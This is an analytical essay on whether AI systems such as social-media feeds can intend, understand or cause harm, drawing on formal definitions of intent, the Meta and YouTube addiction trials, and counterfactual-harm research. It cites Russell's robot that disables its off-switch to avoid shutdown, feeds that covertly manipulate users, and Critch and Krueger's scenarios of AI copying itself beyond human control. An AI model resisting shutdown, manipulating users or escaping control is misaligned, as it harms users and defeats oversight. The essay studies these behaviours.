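Testing software for intent requires a more exact definition than the ones courts use. English judges have tended to leave the meaning of "intent" to the jury's good sense. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, offered a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They describe an agent by what it believes about causes, how probable it thinks each situation is, and how much it values each outcome. The agent's expected utility (EU) from an act is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

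To find out whether an agent does act a in order to affect some feature X of the world, we imagine that X will turn out as it would have under a, whatever the agent does. If some other act a′ would then serve the agent at least as well, affecting X was part of the reason for choosing a:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with X fixed as it would be under a)

If the agent had several reasons, X may have to be a group of features, but the group must contain no unnecessary features. The agent must also consider the intended result possible and like it at least as well as any other possible result for X.

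*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its basic version, an agent intends to cause a result if some other act would be at least as good once that result was guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 40 to him, so he gains 60 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would gain 100 by leaving the garage alone, so he intends to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain 60 by burning the garage and nothing by leaving it alone, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

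By the same definition, Russell's coffee robot intends to prevent its shutdown, because it could skip disabling its switch if someone guaranteed that it would stay on. Ward and colleagues also consider a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who is unlikely to survive surgery and certain to die without it. If the patient dies, the surgeon has caused the death but did not intend it, because a guarantee that the patient would die without surgery gives the surgeon no reason to withhold the operation.

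Intent in this sense depends on what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

Ward and colleagues object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can count an agent as intending something it does not believe it can influence. Their own final definition therefore takes into account the particular circumstances in which the result occurs. For example, suppose a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If the submarine then heads for the mines, the spy is pleased but did not intentionally cause this, because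 it would have happened whatever signal he had sent.

They also prove that, in the kind of diagram Kasirzadeh and Evans used to study feeds, an agent can intend a result only if the result lies on a path from the agent's decision to its score. A diagram can therefore rule out an intention but can't establish one.

These definitions depart from the law on Bob's destruction of Alice's car. A court could find that he destroyed it knowingly, and for many offences acting knowingly is as serious as acting on purpose. Ashton therefore offers separate definitions of direct, oblique and ulterior intent, based on legal precedent rather than psychology or ethics. For direct intent, an algorithm must have had another option, foreseen that its act could cause the result, and aimed at that result. For oblique intent, it need not have aimed at the result, but it must have expected the result to be an almost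 certain side effect of achieving its aim.

Ulterior intent is an intent to do or bring about something later. In English law, a burglar can be guilty as soon as he enters a building intending to steal. This matters for software because programs often contain rules for their future conduct, such as "if the user is about to leave, send a notification". Ashton suggests that an algorithm released with a fixed set of such rules is arguably committed to following them, so an investigator could look for intent in what it would do as well as in what it has done.

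Ashton expects oblique intent to be the most important of these for algorithms. He thinks an algorithm that doesn't aim at a crime is more likely to commit one as a side effect of pursuing something else. Oblique intent should also be easier to establish, because the court doesn't have to identify the algorithm's aim.

### Does the feed intend to change its user?

These definitions give different answers for the invented feed that shows a user one post a day for three days. A heated post makes the user click on later heated posts with probability 0.8, and a planner chooses posts to maximize total clicks.

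If heated posts start at 0.4 of a click, the planner sends three of them and expects 2.0 clicks in total. To apply the basic test of Ward and colleagues, suppose the user's tastes would shift after the first day anyway. The planner could then send a calm post, for 0.5 of a click, followed by two heated posts, for 0.8 each. This would bring 2.1 clicks, more than the 2.0 from three heated posts, so by this test the planner intends the shift.

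If heated posts start at 0.6, three of them bring 2.2 clicks. If the shift were guaranteed, a calm post followed by two heated ones would bring only 2.1, so the planner would not change its plan and, by the basic test, does not intend the shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering gave the same answer as the basic test in both cases.

However, Ward and colleagues refine the basic test to allow for several reasons at once. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, though no single reason would be enough. They count all three results as intended. The planner that starts at 0.6 has two reasons to send a heated post on the first day, because the post is more likely to get a click and because it changes the user. If we guarantee only the first-day click rate of 0.6, a calm post followed by two heated ones brings 2.0 clicks. If we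 also guarantee the change in the user, it brings 2.2, the same as the planner's own choice. The alternative is as good only with both guarantees, so the refined test counts both results as intended.

The planner also obliquely intends the shift in Ashton's sense if it predicts the shift, since in the example the shift is certain once the user has seen a heated post. The myopic ranker, which looks only at today's clicks, does not intend the shift by any of these tests, even when it sends the same posts as the planner. Knowing whether the algorithm intends the shift therefore helps little in judging whether the feed is harmful. It is more useful for predicting whether the feed would switch to calm posts if its engineers prevented the shift.

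### Habits, and acting as if

Many learning systems do not predict anything about their users. In reinforcement learning, a model-free learner records only how much reward each action has led to in each situation. It can learn to send heated posts because they eventually brought more clicks, without representing the change in the user that caused the extra clicks. Ashton mentions such programs as a difficulty for his definitions, which require an agent to foresee results. Model-free programs have nevertheless learned to play some games better than any human.

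On one view, a model-free learner has a habit-like kind of intentionality. Psychologists similarly distinguish habits from goal-directed actions in animals. In experiments around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repulsive by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Rats with moderate training pressed the lever less, as if they knew it produced the pellets. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. They had learned to press because it produced food, but their pressing no longer depended on wanting the food.

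A model-free feed resembles the overtrained rats. If its users' tastes started to shift on their own, it would keep sending heated posts at first, until further training corrected it. By Ward and colleagues' test, it seems to intend the shift only if we let it learn before testing it. A court that looks only for foresight would find none in this program. But the habit still has a purpose in the sense that training kept it because it worked, so it could do as much harm as a deliberate plan, though it would adapt more slowly to obstacles.

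*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, the 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues, avoids the question of inner states by asking how a system behaves. It describes manipulation along four axes:

- incentive: whether changing a person would raise the system's score
- intent: whether the system behaves as if it were pursuing that incentive
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them
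- harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off

Carroll and colleagues define manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness. They treat harm separately because people disagree about what is harmful, and because someone can be manipulated for their own good. A feed could easily be covert. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down on X, most participants noticed no change. Intent is harder to establish. Ward and colleagues say it is not precisely clear what it means to act "as if" pursuing an incentive, and they offer their own definition of intent partly to fill that gap.

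All of these tests are hard to carry out on a commercial product. Those that refer to beliefs require an investigator to know what the system predicts and what it values. An English judge once told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton replies that people can look inside an algorithm, but this is much truer of a short program with explicit forecasts than of a neural network with millions of settings. Outsiders also rarely have access to a company's network.

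Ward and colleagues also give a test based on behaviour alone. They prove that it agrees with the test based on beliefs, but only for an agent that always finds the best policy when its surroundings change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Their example of a recommender shows why an investigator must vary the surroundings. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, and it can either match the user's taste for comedy or drama or send something addictive. Both methods score 1 every time, so an investigator can't tell from the score which one the system uses. If the user were immune to addictive videos, sending them would fail, but matching the user's taste would still work. Engineers can simulate such a user, but they can't make real people immune.

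### Should the law ask about an algorithm's intent?

Because the law relies on intent, nobody may be held responsible for some harms. A person who uses an algorithm as a tool for a crime is guilty, just as if he had used a crowbar. But an algorithm may learn, without anyone telling it to, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. Ashton, following the lawyers Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, calls this a hard AI crime. The owner can't be an accessory, because an accessory must assist in a crime, and in law a program can't commit one.

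Laws that require intent are hardest to apply to algorithms when the purpose is what makes the act illegal. Traders place and cancel orders all day, but it is illegal to place an order intending to cancel it, so as to mislead the market about supply or demand. This is called "spoofing". A program that learned by trial and error that cancelled orders move prices in its favour might do the same thing as a spoofer, but a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone with the required intent.

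Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a way around this in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They think that present AI systems lack human-like intentions, and worry that a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. They argue that the law should judge AI by objective standards of conduct, which don't depend on what the actor thought. A court could ask whether a system acted with reasonable care, or presume that it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Since a program can't pay damages, these standards would apply in practice to the people and companies that design, deploy and use it.

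The presumption closely resembles the House of Lords' rule of 1960, which English lawyers soon abandoned. Critics objected that the rule could convict a person of murder for a thought he never had. That objection matters much less for a program, which nobody will send to prison, but it matters again if a court uses the presumption to convict the program's owner of a serious crime. Ayres and Balkin's approach therefore fits compensation better than punishment. A duty of reasonable care also needs a standard of comparison, and it isn't obvious whether that should be a careful person or a well-designed machine. Ashton reports Abbott's argument that if human drivers and self-driving cars were held to the same standard, it would become very strict for humans as the cars improved.

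The law could instead attribute intent to an AI system without making it a legal person. A court can describe how a system selects its actions without giving it the rights and duties that a legal person holds. Attributing intent could help with offences such as spoofing, where the purpose of an act determines whether it is illegal and a duty of care fits badly. The law would still need a test of intent like those of Ashton or Ward and colleagues, with their practical difficulties, and a rule for deciding which human or company pays.

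The European Union's AI Act relies partly on intent. Article 5, in force for this ban since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that the provider need not have intended the harm.

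A feed that shifts its users' tastes by accident does not automatically break Article 5. Manipulative and deceptive techniques are covered only if they are "purposefully" so, though this condition does not apply to subliminal techniques. The system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A regulator would therefore have to identify a forbidden technique as well as a harmful effect, but the company could not defend itself merely by showing that its objective was watch time.

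When a program follows fixed rules, a court can look for intent in the person who wrote them. Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute that reached Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left its software with no prices except those offered by B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's program had a fallback price for an empty market, which its programmer had set nine months earlier, and several trades went through at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake the other side knew about. The court held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when he wrote the program. Quoine lost the argument because it could not show he had known that anyone accepting the price would do so by mistake. This approach is harder to apply to a program that learns its behaviour after the programmer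 has finished.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A jury in Los Angeles considered the design of social media in the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. She said she had become addicted to them and that this had contributed to her depression, distress about her body and suicidal thoughts. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

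Her lawyers accused Meta and YouTube of negligence and of failing to warn users about the risks. Neither claim required proof that anyone wanted to hurt her. The lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, which never reaches the end of a page, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. had seen, and the companies objected many times that the questioning was coming too close to it.

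On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies, Meta and YouTube, liable. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. They found that the companies had negligently designed and operated their platforms, and had known the platforms could harm minors but had not given adequate warning. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The damages came to $6 million, half compensatory and half punitive.

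To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". In California law, "malice" includes despicable conduct by someone who wilfully and consciously disregards other people's safety, as well as conduct intended to injure. A company that knows its product is dangerous to children and keeps selling it unchanged may therefore be malicious in law, even if it wishes them no harm. In Ashton's hierarchy, such conduct is closer to recklessness than to purpose.

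The jury thus had to consider the companies' knowledge, not their algorithms'. CBS News reports that the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued throughout that Meta and YouTube were aware of harm to children and put profits first. The heads of Meta and Instagram testified because they could be asked what they had known and decided. The design features at issue also did not require intelligence. Autoplay can start the next video on a fixed timer, and the ranking program that chooses the video may have no concept of a child.

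KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury concluded the companies had deliberately built their apps to be addictive. But a company can intend to hold a child's attention without intending to make her depressed, even if it knows that depression is a risk. Under Ward and colleagues' basic test, the company would intend the depression only if the depression helped to keep her watching and the company chose its design partly for that reason.

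Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, disputed the verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, so Section 230 should have protected the company completely. The objection has some force, because endless scrolling wouldn't hold anyone's attention without content. The plaintiff's side could answer that she would have spent less time on the same videos if the next one hadn't started automatically. Both may be right. The harm would then have come from the content and the design together, and it would be artificial to make a jury ignore either one.

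Meta also said that teenage mental health is too complex to be linked to a single app. The verdict contradicts this less directly than it may seem to, because the jury had to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to one person, and a factor can be substantial without being the only one. The verdict also doesn't settle the scientific dispute about teenagers in general, since a design could badly affect a few heavy users while having a small average effect. Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, although autoplay works in much the same way on both.

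Judge Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported on 15 July that YouTube had appealed too. A higher court could still decide that the line between design and content was drawn in the wrong place.

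### The August trial and the settlements

A larger trial began in August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. Four states, representing a larger group, accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hiding what it knew about the risks, and unlawfully collecting data about children under 13. Again the evidence was largely about what people knew. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, that internal studies found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company publicly acknowledged. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly when very few teenagers used it.

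The trial ended in its second week with a settlement, so the jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the deal within hours. Novak Jones (2026) puts the maximum at $18 billion in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. About $5 billion of the settlement depends on whether Meta's competitors reach similar terms, which gives Meta some protection if they don't.

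The agreed changes address the product's effects and do not require anyone to prove intent. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will stop showing the number of likes on minors' posts, and an independent auditor will have wide access to its information. Young users will also be able to choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation, which is the only change aimed directly at ranking. Based on a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, this option might reduce the time young people spend there, though the participants were adults.

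Other cases have had mixed results. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta in March to pay $375 million for breaking state child protection law. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Associated Press, 2026). But *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that a California appeals court refused in November to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok.

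The second test case in Los Angeles ended without a verdict. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with the two young plaintiffs, and Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling early keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Settling therefore keeps the public from learning what the companies knew, the evidence these claims depend on. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027.

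## Must a system understand its effects to be dangerous?

The people suing Meta and YouTube relied on what executives knew, because courts hold companies, not programs, responsible for harm. But a program's model of people affects what it is likely to do to them. A program with no such model might be fairly safe, because it can't plan to hurt anyone, or it might be reckless, because it can't detect when it is hurting someone.

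### Three levels of understanding

Suppose an app sends Ann a notification at one in the morning, and she stays up for another hour. The table describes three programs that might have sent it.

| Level | What the program represents | Why it sends the notification |
|---|---|---|
| No model of people | People often open notifications at this hour | Ann's sleep appears nowhere in its data |
| Prediction without weight | Ann will stay up and be tired tomorrow | Only opened notifications raise its score |
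| Recognition of harm | Ann will stay up, and this is bad for her | It pursues something else more strongly than her welfare |

A simple ranker has no model of people in this sense. It predicts whether Ann will click, which is a small part of her behaviour, but not how clicking will affect her. A long-horizon planner may also lack such a model. If it has only learned which posts bring clicks over several weeks, it resembles the overtrained rats that pressed a lever out of habit. A planner that chooses posts by forecasting how Ann's tastes will change does predict an effect on her, though probably only one that matters for clicks.

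It is harder to tell whether a language model, a program trained to predict text, understands its effects. It can explain why losing sleep is bad for people, so it seems to recognise harm. But in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the Google DeepMind researchers Richens and Everitt noted that specialists disagreed about whether such models reason about causes or get the right answers some other way. A language model can also state that an act is harmful and then carry it out, so its explanations are a poor guide to its conduct.

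### Harm without a model of people

Simple statistical systems can do harm on a large scale. Many American hospitals used a program to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated this as a measure of how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program could predict costs accurately and still have this effect, and nothing in it represented illness, race or fairness.

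Could a system without understanding do something much worse? Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss how AI could cause human extinction, and deliberately avoid assuming that the AI would be superintelligent or even as intelligent as a human. They use the word "prepotent" for an AI system or technology that meets two conditions once people deploy it:

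- its effects on the world are at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions
- no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse those effects, even if they all agreed to try

Neither condition mentions intelligence or intent. Critch and Krueger suggest it might be enough for a system to outdo the world's scientists and engineers, persuade nations to give up control of their resources, or copy itself and use up resources too fast for people to intervene. They compare rapid copying to a virus, which can kill a large animal as a side effect of taking its cells apart to make more virus. The virus has to get past the animal's immune system, but it doesn't need general intelligence to do that.

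Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned only if people could not survive its effects, but they think most such systems would be misaligned unless someone took great care to prevent it. People need oxygen, liquid water, a narrow range of temperatures and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore remove something people need. Like arguments about randomly chosen goals, this argument is weaker because engineers do not pick their machines at random. Critch and Krueger accept that enough care might make a prepotent system survivable, but say they can't tell how much would be enough.

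Social media feeds meet neither condition. They have changed politics and habits less than farming changed the Earth, and people could switch them off. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 doesn't qualify either. Competing trading programs helped drive American share prices down steeply, but prices had largely recovered within the hour. Critch and Krueger use the crash to illustrate how interacting algorithms can surprise their owners. They judged the AI of 2020 too limited to threaten human survival.

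The second condition also excludes some very serious dangers. People could stop burning coal if everyone agreed to, so coal-burning is not unstoppable in this sense. In practice people disagree, and some profit from continuing. An AI system that people could stop, but never agreed to stop, could likewise be disastrous without being prepotent.

Leaving understanding out of a definition doesn't prove that a system could become unstoppable without understanding. People would try to stop a machine in many ways, such as cutting its power, blocking its network or deceiving it. A machine with no model of these threats would need to be too fast or too widespread for any of them to work. Viruses survive some countermeasures by mutating, but people still eradicated the smallpox virus.

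Critch and Krueger describe another route, involving many systems. Automated companies might take over mining, manufacturing and finance until they could trade with one another without human workers or customers. People would then have no economic leverage over them, and the companies' waste or use of resources might make the Earth uninhabitable. Each company's software could be good at its own business without representing what the companies were together doing to humanity. This is speculative, but it seems a more plausible way for people to lose control than a single machine that resists everyone by accident.

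### Would a better feed do more damage?

Stuart Russell thinks today's feed algorithms would do more damage if they understood people. In a podcast interview for the World Economic Forum, he said that a feed's algorithm "doesn't know that human beings exist at all". It represents a person only as a record of perhaps the last hundred or thousand items it showed them and whether they clicked on each one. Russell expects algorithms that know people have minds, with particular weaknesses, to be much more effective at changing them. He said it feels a little like a paradox that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome".

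He was more cautious about the evidence. Companies keep the relevant data private, and he called what outsiders have seen suggestive but "not conclusive". He based his statement that feeds have learned to manipulate people on mathematical models.

Extending the invented three-day feed shows when Russell would be right. As before, a calm post gets a click with probability 0.5. A heated post gets one with probability 0.4, or 0.8 if an earlier heated post has changed the user. Suppose now that heated posts change only some users, the susceptible ones. Three heated posts then bring an average of 2.0 clicks from a susceptible user and 1.2 from any other user, while three calm posts bring an average of 1.5 from either kind.

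| Share of users who are susceptible | Planner that can't tell who is susceptible | Planner that can tell |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | Sends everyone calm posts (1.5 clicks per user) and changes nobody | Sends heated posts to the susceptible fifth (1.6 clicks per user) and changes them |
| One half | Sends everyone heated posts (1.6 clicks per user) and changes half | Sends heated posts to the susceptible half (1.75 clicks per user) and changes the same half |

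When few users are susceptible, better knowledge of people makes the outcome worse, as Russell says. When half are susceptible, the same people change under either planner, but the better-informed one spares everyone else the heated posts. The planner's knowledge doesn't help susceptible users in either case, because their welfare doesn't count towards its score.

Evidence from X supports part of this argument. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 Americans' stated values with their feeds. The study collected the feeds through a browser extension in September and October 2024, with participant quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from the accounts people followed reflected their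 values, so the mismatch between feeds and values arose in the algorithm's selection.

It came mainly from replies. These were only 6.8% of the interactions, but X's formula weighted them heavily. If the 2023 weights still applied in 2024, and all the other interactions were likes or reposts, replies would make up half to two-thirds of the weighted total. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more willing to reply to posts they dislike, but he didn't want to speculate.

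Stanford HAI summarised the finding by saying that the algorithm drifts further from what users care about as it gets smarter at reading behaviour. The study did not test this, because it observed the algorithm X was using at the time and did not compare better predictors with worse ones. But the study does make the claim plausible, because a program that forecasts angry replies more accurately will find more posts that provoke them, as long as the formula rewards replies.

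X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the company had known about the problem and had largely fixed it. He confirmed that the program's predictions of replies had contributed most to "ragebait". He said that X had recently given these predictions 15 times as much weight for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X improved the feed by changing which replies counted most, without changing how well the program predicted them.

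More knowledge of people can also help a feed serve them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that uses a model to identify the values each post expresses, then ranks posts by the weights users give those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds fitted users' own values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. This approach requires a richer model of what posts mean to people than counting clicks does. However, users might see less that challenges them, and Epstein called the prospect of echo chambers built on values "very scary".

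People may also enjoy such a feed less in the moment. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. A company that wants to keep its customers might therefore have a commercial reason to learn what they would ideally want as well as their habits.

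### Counting what would have happened otherwise

To avoid harming people, a system needs some way of telling when it has harmed them. Harm is more than a bad outcome, since a patient may die despite good treatment. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on a common philosophical account, in which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the actual result with the result of a default action, such as giving no treatment:

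expected harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U under the action)

Here U measures how good the result is for the person. Because of the maximum, only cases in which the person would have done better under the default add to the harm. Cases in which the action helped count separately as benefit.

In their example, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the rest.

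| Share of patients who | Mild drug | Strong drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

With the mild drug, half of the unaffected 40% recover on their own, which brings survival to 80%. Both drugs raise survival by 30 percentage points, so a program that compares only survival rates rates them equally. Most doctors would prefer the mild drug, because it never kills a patient who would have lived. Richens and colleagues build this preference into the program's score by subtracting expected harm multiplied by a number λ. If λ is 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the strong one 0.7.

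Penalising risk doesn't have the same effect as penalising harm. Suppose an investor expects her $80 stake to return $100, with a standard deviation of $100, and lets an AI assistant manage it. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variation in the return treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. It never chooses the guaranteed $10, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. An assistant that penalises harm compares each option with leaving the investment alone, and takes the guaranteed $10 if the penalty is large enough.

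Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model of its effects based on randomised trials. They defined harm as a patient's symptoms improving less than they would have without the drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg could cut expected harm by half while giving up 0.2% of the effect, or by 90% while giving up 2%. These are a model's estimates for a simple measure of harm and not a guide to prescribing, but they show that looking only at the average effect can hide large differences in harm.

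Richens and colleagues then prove that a program must sometimes do needless harm if its objective depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise. They count harm as needless if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and less harmful. For any such objective, some change in conditions will lead the program to do needless harm, even if its designers retrain it after the change. The result assumes that the person's welfare depends on outcomes as well as on the action chosen, and that the program has at least two alternatives to the default action.

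Retraining may not help. In the two-drug example, suppose an engineer makes the program avoid the strong drug by penalising deaths that follow its use. The drugs then swap effects, perhaps because patients now have a different strain of the disease. The once-mild drug now cures 80% of patients and kills the rest, while the other cures 60% and harms nobody. Survival is still 80% with either drug, so the program's new data look just like the old, and it keeps choosing the drug that now kills people. Penalising deaths equally for both drugs would not make it favour the harmless one either.

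The theorem proves that such conditions exist, but not that they are common. A program might run for years without meeting them. Any problems in the definition of harm also carry over to the theorem. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm partly by comparison with a default level of welfare, rather than with what a default action would have led to. Richens and colleagues answer that this definition sometimes labels harmless acts as harmful, and that nobody could compute it for a model as complicated as the one for drug doses.

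Whether a social media feed counts as harmful depends heavily on the default it is compared with. An algorithmic feed might do a user no harm compared with a chronological one, while both might be harmful compared with an evening offline. Also, an experiment that finds no average effect on well-being can't by itself rule out harm. If a feed lowers well-being by a point for one user in ten and raises it by a point for another one in ten, its average effect is zero, but its expected harm is 0.1 points per user.

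Researchers have already used the idea of counterfactual harm in a simpler setting, where the default is clear. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers. The software causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the list. Designers set a limit on how often this may happen on average, and the method looks for settings that stay within it.

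Knowing how much harm an action would do protects people only if the system gives that harm the right weight, because a malicious agent would need the same calculation as a careful doctor. If the weight, λ, is zero, the program ignores harm. If λ is negative, the program will sacrifice some of the person's welfare to cause more harm.

### Why capable systems need a model of causes

Engineers may not be able to build a capable system that doesn't understand its effects. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that does well under a large enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model represents what would happen if someone intervened. For instance, it would represent that pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't make it rain, even though a falling barometer predicts rain.

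"Doing well" here means having low regret, which is the gap between an agent's average score and the best possible one. The changes are interventions, such as fixing one feature of the environment at a certain value. Richens and Everitt show how to work out the causal model from the agent's decisions alone, by finding the points at which a change in conditions makes the agent switch to a different decision.

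Suppose a program guesses each morning whether a lawn is wet, and scores a point if it is right. We tell it that there is a probability q that someone has forced the sprinkler on, and that otherwise someone has covered the lawn so that it is certainly dry. If the program starts guessing "wet" when q rises above 0.625, its behaviour implies that the sprinkler wets the lawn 80% of the time, because wet and dry are then equally likely at the switching point (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). We then repeat the test with the sprinkler forced off instead of on. If the program now guesses "dry" at every value of q, its behaviour reflects the difference the sprinkler makes. A program that had only a record of how often the lawn had been wet in the past could not do well in both tests.

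Richens and Everitt apply this to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms, and so must any medical AI that can do the same job. The smaller the agent's regret, the more accurate its causal model must be. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of a causal model.

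This is a thin sense of understanding. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent consults it or could explain it. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell gave the example of an eyelid that closes when a finger comes too near. Closing it is rational, but the brain doesn't first calculate how bad a scratched eye would be. There is some evidence that trained networks do more than react by reflex. In a 2022 experiment that Richens and Everitt describe, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training.

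The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as predicting or classifying, so it does not apply to a feed that changes its users. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and later work has dealt with agents that do affect their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it can reliably achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals. Researchers can recover a model from such an agent with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how many steps ahead the goals require the agent to plan, so quadrupling n halves the error.

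That proof assumed that the agent could see the whole state of its environment, which no feed or robot can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it and that act partly at random. It also shows that less general agents, too, must have learned something about their environment. Neither proof implies that an agent's model is complete. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and researchers use the term for several quite different things.

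The gaps in a system's model depend on what the system is for. Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees a model only of things that affect the agent's score. A feed scored on clicks must represent Ann's tiredness if it changes what she clicks on, but it can ignore damage to her health that never affects her clicks. Her health is relevant to many more of the tasks of a general assistant that books her appointments, edits her work and advises her on medicines. More general systems should therefore understand more of their effects on people, though they may still miss effects that make no difference to their tasks.

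Understanding its effects doesn't make a system care about them. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main result: a good enough causal model allows an agent to find good strategies for any objective that depends on the same features of the world. A program with a causal model of what keeps Ann awake could use it to help her sleep or to keep her scrolling.

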